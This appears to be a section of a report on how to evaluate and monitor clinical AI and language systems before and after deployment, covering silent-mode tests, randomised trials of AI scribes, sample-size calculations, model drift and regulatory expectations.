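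Silent mode also measures accuracy more cleanly than live use, because staff who act on a live warning may prevent the event it predicted, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test outside language systems. Researchers at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months, hid its predictions from clinicians, and compared them with how long the children actually stayed.

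A silent run can't show whether anyone would follow the system's advice, and it doesn't suit every system. Developers can test a scribe silently by having it draft notes that nobody uses, but a chatbot that takes a patient's history has to talk to the patient. Its developers have to go straight from tests with role-players or simulated patients to a supervised pilot.

Raman and colleagues propose a similar sequence, built around the assumptions on their BenchmarkCards. Once the system can handle a sample of real conversations, the evaluator runs behavioural studies or trials, starting with the assumptions about users that matter most and have the least evidence. If an assumption fails, the hospital may be able to change the workflow instead of the software. For system A, staff might book every flagged patient automatically and let the nurse cancel, so it would matter less whether she notices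 each flag.

### How much can the system do before a person checks it?

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs into four levels, L0 to L3, by what they are allowed to do. It recommends measures for each level, such as accuracy and readability for systems that give general information, or safe use of other software for systems that prepare orders. It gives less guidance on which kinds of study to run. The last column of this table applies the four stages to the paper's levels.

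| Level | What the system may do | Example | Reasonable evidence before routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Give general information, with no personal advice | Explain what an MRI scan is | Accuracy tests, and a check that readers understand the answers |
| L1 | Extract or summarise information | List the medicines in a discharge note | Local records, silent mode, and a pilot that counts errors by severity |
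| L2 | Recommend something for a particular patient | Say whether an MRI scan is appropriate | A controlled trial of users' decisions, and of patients' health if errors could be dangerous |
| L3 | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Draft an order for a scan and queue it for signature | The evidence for L2, plus a test of whether reviewers catch bad orders |

Ye and colleagues stress that each level inherits the problems of the levels below it. For example, a system that drafts orders can still misread a note.

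Autonomy is only a rough guide to risk. Producing a medicine list is an L1 task, but leaving a blood thinner off that list could kill someone. A system's level can also rise in practice if, for example, a doctor signs every order from an L3 system without reading it, because the system is then effectively unsupervised. A hospital should ask how often people really check the output, and what happens to a patient when they don't.

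### A supervised pilot of Google's chatbot

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an LLM-based chatbot from Google, at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor or nurse practitioner, who received the transcript and a summary.

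A physician watched every conversation live and had to step in if anyone was in danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review all the data.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The team also replaced the underlying model halfway through because the first had become too slow, so each model had only about 50 conversations, and its rate could be as high as about 6%. Triage staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the result doesn't cover some of the riskiest conversations.

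The supervisors also made remarks to three patients. In one case they clarified when to seek emergency care, and in another they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A clinic that removed the supervisors would need another way to catch such problems.

Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of these cases and put it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis.

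The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved care. Clinicians who answered the survey generally found its output useful, though 16 of the 60 responses came from clinicians who hadn't had a chance to read it. A sensible next study would randomly assign patients to chat with AMIE or go straight to their appointment, then count missed diagnoses and needless tests in both groups. The pilot gives good reason to run that trial under supervision, but much less reason to let AMIE work alone.

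### What to measure for a scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Clinicians buy scribes mainly to spend less time typing, so an evaluation should primarily measure clinicians' time and exhaustion rather than patients' recovery. The main harm to watch for is mistakes in the notes.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The two-month trial's primary measure was the time physicians spent in each note, as recorded by computer logs.

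| Compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits where physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time per note (95% confidence interval) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Change in work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| How often physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, on a five-point scale | 2.7 ("occasionally") | 2.8 ("occasionally") |

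Only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time, but the two intervals overlap so much that the trial doesn't show it to be the better product. Physicians used Nabla in fewer than a third of visits. If it saved no time in the other visits, it cut writing time by roughly a third in the visits where they used it.

The exhaustion scores are weaker evidence than the logs, because physicians knew whether they had a scribe and may have answered accordingly. The error ratings are also limited, because physicians could report only the inaccuracies they noticed, and the dangerous ones are those that go unnoticed. They reported one adverse event, which was mild.

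In a second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe from the company Abridge (*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that burnout fell by 20%, while professional fulfilment showed only a trend towards improvement. Time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes a day, and work outside working hours by 30 minutes.

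The 30-minute saving depended on a few extreme values, some of them artefacts of how the team had processed the logs. When Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. But the saving in notes stayed at about 20 minutes after a similar check, with a confidence interval from 15 to 26.

Clinicians' own estimates of time saved can differ greatly from usage logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day writing notes, while most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The survey and the logs covered somewhat different people and activities, but a hospital that wants to measure time saved should use logs.

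The right comparison also depends on what the hospital is deciding. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two products in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, and one product saved about three minutes a day more than the other. This design helps a hospital choose between the two, but it can't show how much of the fall in burnout was due to having a scribe, because no group went without one.

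### Counting the dangerous mistakes

Average quality scores are a poor measure of safety. At Wisconsin, an LLM grader gave 7,966 sampled notes a mean of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. If all the other notes scored 5, that average could come from about 4,500 notes that each lost one point for a small slip, or from about 1,100 seriously inaccurate notes that each got the lowest score of 1.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to grade each error by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteers checked 356 draft notes from their own visits. The median overall score was perfect, yet 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm. One included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician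 had never proposed. Omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18% of drafts.

Physicians are supposed to fix such errors before signing, but they made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. If dangerous drafts were as likely as any others to go unedited, about 0.8% of notes, or 60 of the 7,545 that the scribe produced, would enter the record with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because physicians probably edit bad drafts more often than good ones, or higher, because they may correct a spelling and miss a serious error. A pilot should therefore compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, at least for a sample.

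In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) want studies to follow errors further, into referrals, medicine lists and later notes. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor cannot tell from the note that anything is missing. Physicians have to read each draft anyway, and entering the ratings in Taylor and colleagues' survey took a median of 38 seconds, so a hospital could collect ratings on many drafts. Tracing an error through a year of records would take much longer, so it would make more sense for a sample of the serious errors.

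### What to measure for a screening system

A screening system is useful only if the people it finds then get effective help. *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. When a clinician opened a high-risk patient's chart, an alert recommended consulting an addiction specialist. The preprint, *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (2024), gives detailed results for 51,760 hospital stays. It compares eight months of 2023, when the alerts were active, with the same months of 2021 and 2022.

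The primary measure was the share of patients who had a consultation. It was 1.35% before the alerts and 1.51% with them, which met the test for "non-inferiority", meaning that the share hadn't fallen by more than a small margin. The test was easy to pass because doctors could still refer patients on their own, as before, so an alert that everyone ignored would probably have passed too. Only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly through the alert.

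Among patients who had a consultation, the share readmitted within 30 days fell from 13.7% in the earlier periods to 7.9% in 2023. After adjustment, the odds of readmission were 47% lower (95% confidence interval, 9% to 70% lower). The researchers estimate that this amounts to about 16 fewer readmissions.

The alerts can't easily account for the whole reduction in readmissions. At the old rate, the 34 patients referred through the alert would have had about five readmissions, so preventing all five would explain less than a third of the reduction. Alerts may have reminded doctors to arrange other consultations themselves, but the reduction could also have come from a change in which patients saw a specialist. Comparing only patients who had a consultation is risky because the alert could affect who is in that group. In 2023 the group already included fewer patients with unhealthy alcohol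 use.

Readmissions among all adults in the hospital didn't change, but that doesn't refute the result, because a difference of 16 readmissions would be hard to detect among roughly 17,600 hospital stays. A fairer test would run the screener silently over the 2021 and 2022 notes, then compare everyone it flagged in each period, whether or not they saw a specialist. That study would still be small, with only 157 flagged stays in 2023.

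Alert counts are also worth measuring. Those 157 stays produced 4,328 alerts, with a median of 10 per stay. Clinicians dismissed most of them, usually without giving a reason. A silent run could have predicted much of this repetition, because the hospital's records show how often clinicians open a chart.

### How many patients does a trial need?

Suppose a clinic network wants to know whether decision support lowers treatment failure from 2.0% of patients to 1.5%. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the system really has that effect. A standard formula gives the number of patients in each arm:

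*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm.

That assumes the network randomises patients one by one. If it randomises clinicians, each clinician's patients will resemble one another a little, because they share the clinician's habits and often a neighbourhood. An extra patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. To allow for this, the network multiplies the number of patients by

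1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 91 patients per clinician, about the number in the Kenyan trial, and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial now needs about 20,500 patients per arm, or 41,000 in total, and some 450 clinicians.

| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to | Per arm, randomising patients | Per arm, randomising clinicians |
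|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,800 |

The number of patients a trial needs depends most on the size of the effect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. It also depends on the correlation, which few clinics know in advance. If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.01, a trial to detect a fall to 1.5% would need about 59,000 patients per arm.

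Following more patients of the same clinicians doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician gives no more information than 100 independent patients. A network with 50 clinicians in each arm can therefore never get the equivalent of more than 5,000 independent patients per arm. It would have to recruit other networks or choose another measure.

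### When is a process measure enough?

Trials that measure process, such as treatment errors, need far fewer patients than trials that measure patient outcomes, because process measures change more often. Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% of visits to 49%, as in the first Penda study, takes about 600 rated records per arm, before allowing for clustering.

A hospital can accept such a measure if earlier trials have shown that improving it improves health, and if the system can't raise it just by changing what clinicians write down. The share of patients who receive a proven medicine would usually qualify, since pharmacy records can confirm it. A reviewer's opinion of a note is a much weaker measure.

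The Wisconsin team counted addiction consultations, which are a good sign that more patients will start treatment but a poor guide to how many will be readmitted. *Hospital Addiction Consultation Service and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Ober, Murray-Krezan and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 325 patients, found that 57.3% of patients offered a consultation service started medication in hospital, compared with 26.7% of the others. *Addiction Consult Services, Mortality, and Acute Care Utilization in Inpatients*, an analysis of another randomised trial, found fewer emergency visits over the following year but no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Even the link to treatment did not appear at Wisconsin, where the share of all patients who received medication for opioid use disorder was 0.76% before the alerts and 0.71% with them.

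Process measures are also reasonable when the decision is easy to reverse. A clinic that can switch a tool off next month needs less certainty than a health service signing a ten-year contract. The clinic should still count serious harms, even if its study is too small to compare them reliably.

### Rolling a system out in steps

Many hospitals have already decided to introduce a system but can't do it everywhere at once. If they choose the order at random, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost. Every group starts without the system and switches to it at a different time, so researchers can compare groups that have it with groups still waiting.

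The 66 clinicians in the Wisconsin scribe trial got the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 and answered the same survey repeatedly. Each clinician therefore served partly as their own comparison, so 66 were enough for 85% power to detect a moderate change in well-being. An ordinary two-group trial with one survey per clinician would have needed about 220.

Few participants were needed because every clinician has a burnout score. A stepped roll-out that measures a rare event, such as treatment failure, still needs thousands of patients. Researchers also have to allow for changes over time, since more people have the system in later weeks, when the flu season may have ended or the vendor may have updated the software. Once the last group starts using the system, there is no comparison group, so late effects are hard to detect.

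In the opioid study, the hospital introduced the alerts for everyone at once, so the researchers had to compare patients from different years. Patients in 2021 and 2022 had more chronic illness and longer stays than those in 2023. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but couldn't adjust for those they didn't measure. Starting the alerts on a few wards at a time, in random order, would have let them compare patients with and without the alerts in the same months.

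### Reporting guidelines

Guidelines list what researchers should disclose, such as the model version and who saw the output. The main ones for these studies are:

- SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a planned trial of an AI system.
- CONSORT-AI covers the report of a finished randomised trial.
- DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of decision support with real users.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.
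- TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models.
- TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD+AI to large language models.
- CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

Silent testing has no formal guideline of its own, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, and researchers use different terms for it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that CANAIRI, an international project, is writing a guideline, and that the project's leader wants silent testing to become mandatory.

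A completed checklist is weak evidence that a study is well designed. The opioid study, for example, followed CONSORT-AI, which is for randomised trials, although it did not randomise participants.

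## Why must evaluation continue after deployment, and how is it done?

A test result describes one version of a system reading one hospital's notes for one group of users. The software, the notes, the patients and the users can all change after deployment, so an old result gradually stops being good evidence about the system in use. A hospital therefore has to keep checking samples of the system's work and should decide in advance what would make it turn the system off.

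Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or its use that alters performance. *Validation is not enough* distinguishes three kinds. Temporal drift has no obvious cause beyond the passing of time, population drift comes from a change in the patients, and workflow-induced drift comes from a change in how staff record or supply information. These kinds can overlap. In a bad flu season, for instance, the patient mix changes and hurried doctors write shorter notes.

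### New hospitals

A system can also lose accuracy just by moving to another hospital. Sarker, Al-Garadi and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Patient-Oriented Natural Language Processing*, point out that the text of notes depends on the type of hospital and the training of the people who write them. Future users may wrongly assume that a score from one set of notes will hold for theirs.

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in performance at a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The researchers trained four medical language models on American notes from the i2b2 programme to find problems, tests and treatments, then evaluated them on local notes that six clinical experts had labelled. They also trained a version of each model on 120 local notes. The table gives the F1 scores.

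| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested on local notes | Trained and tested on local notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), no extra training | 0.77 | 0.91 | – |

All four medical models did much worse on the Pakistani notes. Local training, which took about 1.3 hours on a single processor, recovered most of the loss. But the locally trained versions scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on the American notes, so the training had adapted them to one hospital without improving them in general.

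Some of the drop in score may come from differences in labeling. A model that has learned where American annotators start and end a phrase will lose points when another team marks phrases differently, even if it finds the right illness. The local test set also had only 60 notes, and all of these models are old.

ChatGPT's lead over the other models may not be real, because the team probably scored it by an easier method. Its recall and accuracy are identical in every test, which happens when researchers average recall over all the words, including the many ordinary ones that belong to no medical concept. The other models' figures don't match in this way. ChatGPT's own rise from 0.77 to 0.91 still suggests that the local notes didn't reduce its performance.

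How much accuracy a system loses at a new hospital depends on the task. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, a system developed on epilepsy notes from the University of Pennsylvania was tested on notes from the University of Michigan. It found the text about how often patients had seizures almost as well as it had at Pennsylvania (agreement with human readers was 0.89, against 0.90). But when it had to classify patients as seizure-free or not, agreement fell by 0.12. A hospital that checked only whether the system found the right text would have missed this drop.

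### New notes, patients and rules

Drift over time has been documented in software very like the invented system A. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a model, trained on 1,000 reports from 2016, that looked for follow-up recommendations in radiology reports. Murphy's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* reports that the hospital noticed the model's accuracy declining. *Machine Learning Model Drift* (2022) gives its recall on reports from 2019 and 2020 as 0.66, while a new model trained on both old and recent reports reached 0.80 with similar precision.

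That gap is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Only about 11% of the reports contained a recommendation, so the 485-report test set had roughly 55, and the new model found about eight more of them than the old one. The new model also used a different algorithm, and retraining the original model on recent reports didn't significantly change its recall, which was 0.54 afterward. So part of the improvement may have come from a better algorithm, and retraining isn't a reliable cure for drift.

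*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, an LLM-based system that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. On stored notes, its F1 for current side effects was 0.92. In three months of silent-mode testing on 884 live notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients.

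The live scores also cover whether the clinician blamed the drug and how certain the clinician was, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But the system scored at least 0.92 on those judgements in the stored notes, so they probably don't explain much of the fall. Side effects may also have been rarer in the live notes, which would lower F1 by itself.

New medical rules can reduce a model's performance more than changes in how clinicians write. *Clinical-ShiftEval* (Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan, 2026) simulated rule changes using real Chilean referrals to specialists. Conventional models lost up to 82% of their F1 when the list of specialties changed, and up to 43% when the rule for prioritising a disease changed. LLMs given examples in their instructions lost 35% and 10%, respectively. Someone can rewrite an LLM's instructions in an afternoon, whereas conventional models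 had to be retrained on at least 30% of the new period's data to outperform the LLM methods.

Not every system gets worse after deployment. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a figure of 91% came from 128 combinations of models and data sets in several fields, and isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline. *Time Matters* (Liu, He and Huang, 2024) also found that the loss in performance varied among three biomedical tasks. A hospital can't know in advance how long its test result will hold, so it has to keep measuring the system's performance while the system is in use.

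### Updates and habits

An LLM usually runs on a company's servers, and the company can change it without the hospital installing anything. An update may improve the model on average and still make it worse at one hospital's task. A model can be replaced before even a short study of it ends, as happened during the AMIE pilot in Boston.

Users' habits also change, which can cause harm even when the system's scores stay the same. System A has a recall of 90%, so it misses 20 of every 200 patients with a nodule. At first, staff still read the radiologists' letters and catch 14 of those 20, their old rate of 70%, so 6 patients go without a scan. After a year of good flags, staff may stop reading the letters, and all 20 would then go without a scan even though System A's recall is still 90%.

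Users may also develop the opposite habit and ignore the system after a run of false alarms. The hospital then pays for flags that nobody reads. It can detect either change only by recording what users do.

### A monitoring programme

A hospital could organise the work in five steps:

1. Log each input and output, with the date, the model version, the instructions given to the model and what the user did next.
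2. Run the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers every month and after every update.
3. Have clinicians review a random sample of fresh outputs, plus extra ones where an error would be most dangerous.
4. Count overrides, complaints and incidents, and break the counts down by patient group.
5. Set limits in advance for a warning and for a shutdown, and name a person who can order the shutdown without waiting for a committee.

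If the system gets worse on the fixed cases, the software has changed. If it does as well as ever on those but worse on fresh ones, the likely cause is a change in the notes or the patients. It may take some work to find out which. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a paper on a system used for American veterans, notes that inputs probably change together, because patients who visit less often also have fewer laboratory tests.

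Many hospitals will want an LLM to do some of the reviewing, but that LLM can also drift. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the LLM regrade a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already graded. If its grades for that set change, the LLM has drifted. It can still misjudge new kinds of case while grading the old ones correctly, so clinicians also have to keep grading new outputs. If the LLM blocks outputs before users see them, the clinicians' sample should include both blocked and released outputs.

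*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for each update, so that users can return to the previous version. If a company hosts the LLM, this depends on the company keeping the old version available, and a hospital should get that promise in its contract. The hospital also needs a way to work without the system. For system A, that means having a nurse who still knows how to find nodules in the letters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital shut down a sepsis prediction model after its alerts more than doubled.

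### How many notes should clinicians review?

Suppose an AI scribe has made serious errors in 2% of its notes, and a clinic wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of notes it has to review is

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ is the new one. The 1.645 is for a one-sided test, which detects only a rise, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. The answer is about 390 notes. These would contain about 8 serious errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new rate, so the clinic would raise the alarm at 13 or more.

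Now suppose the clinic writes 100 notes a week and a doctor has time to check 10 of them against recordings.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Notes to review | Time at 10 notes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,400 | 2.7 years |
| 4% | 390 | 39 weeks |
| 6% | 120 | 12 weeks |
| 10% | 40 | 4 weeks |

A small clinic can detect a disaster within a month but needs 39 weeks to notice that serious errors have doubled. In that time the scribe writes 3,900 notes, with about 78 more serious errors than at the old rate. The 39-week figure assumes that the clinic knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 900 notes from each period.

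The clinic can detect a rise in serious errors with fewer notes by choosing which ones to read. Suppose half of these errors are in the 10% of notes that record a change of medicine. The error rate in those notes is then 10%, and if it doubles to 20%, about 70 notes are enough to detect the rise. The clinic writes 10 such notes a week, so the doctor could read them all and detect the rise in seven weeks. Nobody would be checking the other notes, so it would be sensible to add a few of them at random.

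Clinics that use the same scribe can also pool their reviews. Ten clinics reading 10 notes a week each would reach 390 notes in about four weeks. Pooling works well for catching a faulty update, which affects all the clinics at once, but the average could hide a problem at a single clinic.

A rise in errors is harder to detect when it affects only a small group of patients. If 10% of the clinic's patients speak another language at home, a random sample of 10 notes a week includes about one of theirs, and detecting a doubling of errors in that group would take seven and a half years. To detect it sooner, the clinic would have to deliberately review more of those patients' notes or rely on pooled data.

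A hospital that tests five measures in four patient groups every month runs 20 tests, so with a 5% false-alarm rate it should expect about one false alarm a month. It can set a stricter limit for each test, but then it needs more notes. It could also respond to a single alarm by reading more notes, and shut the system down only after a confirmed rise or a death.

### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

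User feedback is very easy to collect, so hospitals would like to use it in place of expert review. Unell and colleagues, who studied the LLM inside a hospital's record system, tried to predict, before the LLM answered, whether users would reject its answer. They trained a simple statistical model on questions whose answers users had rated. For 19 weeks, they tested the model on each new week's ratings and then added that week's data to the training set.

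Their model had an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it used only the wording of the question, its AUC was 0.62. Adding the user's profession and department and which LLM would answer raised it to 0.72. GPT-4.1 did worse when the team asked it to make the same predictions.

The model's usefulness depends on how readily it predicts a rejection. This table shows three settings, tested on 427 rated answers, of which users rejected 168.

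| Setting | Answers flagged | Rejected answers among them | Accepted answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, for withholding an answer | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Balanced | 263 | 138 | 125 |
| Sensitive, for adding a warning | 415 | 167 | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the sensitive setting to trigger warnings or extra checks, because it catches 99% of the rejections. But it also flags 97% of all answers, and users would soon ignore a warning that appears almost every time. The strict setting is more practical. It would have withheld 25 answers, nearly all of which users disliked, but let through 146 other rejected answers.

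The ratings may be most useful for showing a hospital where to look for problems. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. These 50 ratings could come from only a few people, but an expert who read the physicians' ten answers would quickly find out whether the LLM has a problem with heart patients.

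### Why acceptance isn't quality

The cardiology ratings also show why acceptance is an imperfect sign of quality. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may be satisfied with a general summary, while physicians want specifics. If so, the LLM could answer both groups equally well and still get very different ratings. The nurse practitioners may also have missed errors that the physicians noticed. The ratings fit both explanations, so someone has to check the answers against the records to tell which is right.

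People often can't see what is wrong with an answer. In the Nigerian study, for example, health workers nearly always thought the LLM had helped, but physicians saw little improvement in the workers' plans.

Users also rarely give ratings. In the hospital study, they rated 1.6% of interactions and rejected about 39% of the rated answers in the test period. The true rejection rate would be under 1% if users were content with every answer they didn't rate, but about 39% if they would have rejected unrated answers as often as rated ones. The rejection rate could fall because the LLM has improved or because dissatisfied users have stopped using it.

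A hospital can reduce this problem by asking for ratings on a random sample of answers instead of waiting for volunteers. It can also count edits and overrides, which don't depend on anyone clicking a feedback icon. Those counts are ambiguous too, since a doctor who signs a draft unchanged may have checked every line or read none of it.

### When the system changes its own test data

A system that changes care also changes the data used to judge it. Suppose a hospital calculates system A's recall from its booking records, assuming that every patient with a nodule gets a follow-up scan. Once the nurse relies on the flags, the 20 patients whom system A misses never get a scan, so the hospital doesn't count them as patients with nodules and the recall appears to be 100%.

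Reviewers can look for nodules that need follow-up but that system A missed by searching the unflagged reports for words such as "nodule", "mass" and "opacity", and reading the matches. This is better than reading a random sample, because only 20 of the 9,760 unflagged reports describe such a nodule, so a sample of 500 would contain about one.

Successful warnings cause the opposite error, which silent-mode testing avoids. Suppose a system warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff save 30 of them. Only 30 of the 100 now deteriorate, so the system's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%, and it would appear even lower if staff saved more patients. If the developer retrains the system on these records, it may learn that such patients are safe and stop warning about them.

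Errors in generated text can also spread to later documents. If an LLM scribe records a medicine that the patient doesn't take, another LLM may copy it into a discharge summary, and a reviewer who compares the summary with the notes will find that they agree. Reviewers need some evidence that the systems didn't write, such as a recording of the visit, a laboratory result or a phone call to the patient.

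### What regulators and accreditors expect

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals must report deaths. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a model, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. But a 2016 law excludes from device regulation administrative software and some decision-support software whose reasoning a clinician can check, so the makers of many language systems have no duties to the FDA after deployment.

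The main American guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an alliance of health systems and technology companies. They describe it as an initial, high-level document. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should validate a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards according to its risk, and name the people responsible. They should also try to get the vendor's help with testing on a representative local sample. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that hospitals should report adverse events to their governing board, and describes it as plausible that the guidance will affect legal liability.

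The Joint Commission has also launched an AI certificate. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate covers five areas, including monitoring, but doesn't validate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one. The certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for finding bad systems, but not that any particular system is good.

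In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices on the market and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including monitoring by the organisations that use it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

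Since June 2025, Great Britain has had stricter monitoring rules for manufacturers of medical devices, including software that qualifies as a device. In Europe, Britain and America, a program that only counts diagnoses for research will usually fall outside the device rules. That is reasonable for a low-risk tool, but an AI scribe can also fall outside them even when it writes medicine lists that other doctors will rely on.

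### How many hospitals monitor?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor at least some of it. A national survey by the US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals had checked accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored a system after deployment. So about 56% of all hospitals used predictive AI and did some monitoring.

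These figures probably overstate how much hospitals check their models. A hospital could answer yes after a single review of one model, and fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models. The survey questions were about software that predicts risks, bills patients or schedules appointments, rather than language systems in particular.

Hospitals were adopting language systems at the same time. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

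Clinicians also use systems that no hospital has chosen. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. They often asked about treatments outside their own specialty, where they are less able to spot a mistake. If a doctor consults OpenEvidence on a phone, the hospital has no log of the answer, so it can't connect the answer with what happened to the patient.

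Shared incident reports could fill part of this gap. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports can show that the same fault has appeared in several hospitals, but they can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how often each system was used.

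### Who should pay?

Expert review is the main cost. If checking a note against its recording takes five minutes, 390 notes take about 33 hours. At $150 an hour, one round of review costs nearly $4,900. That is about $24 per clinician in a network of 200, but more than $2,400 per clinician in a clinic with two. Small hospitals already use less AI. Healthcare Dive reports that half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

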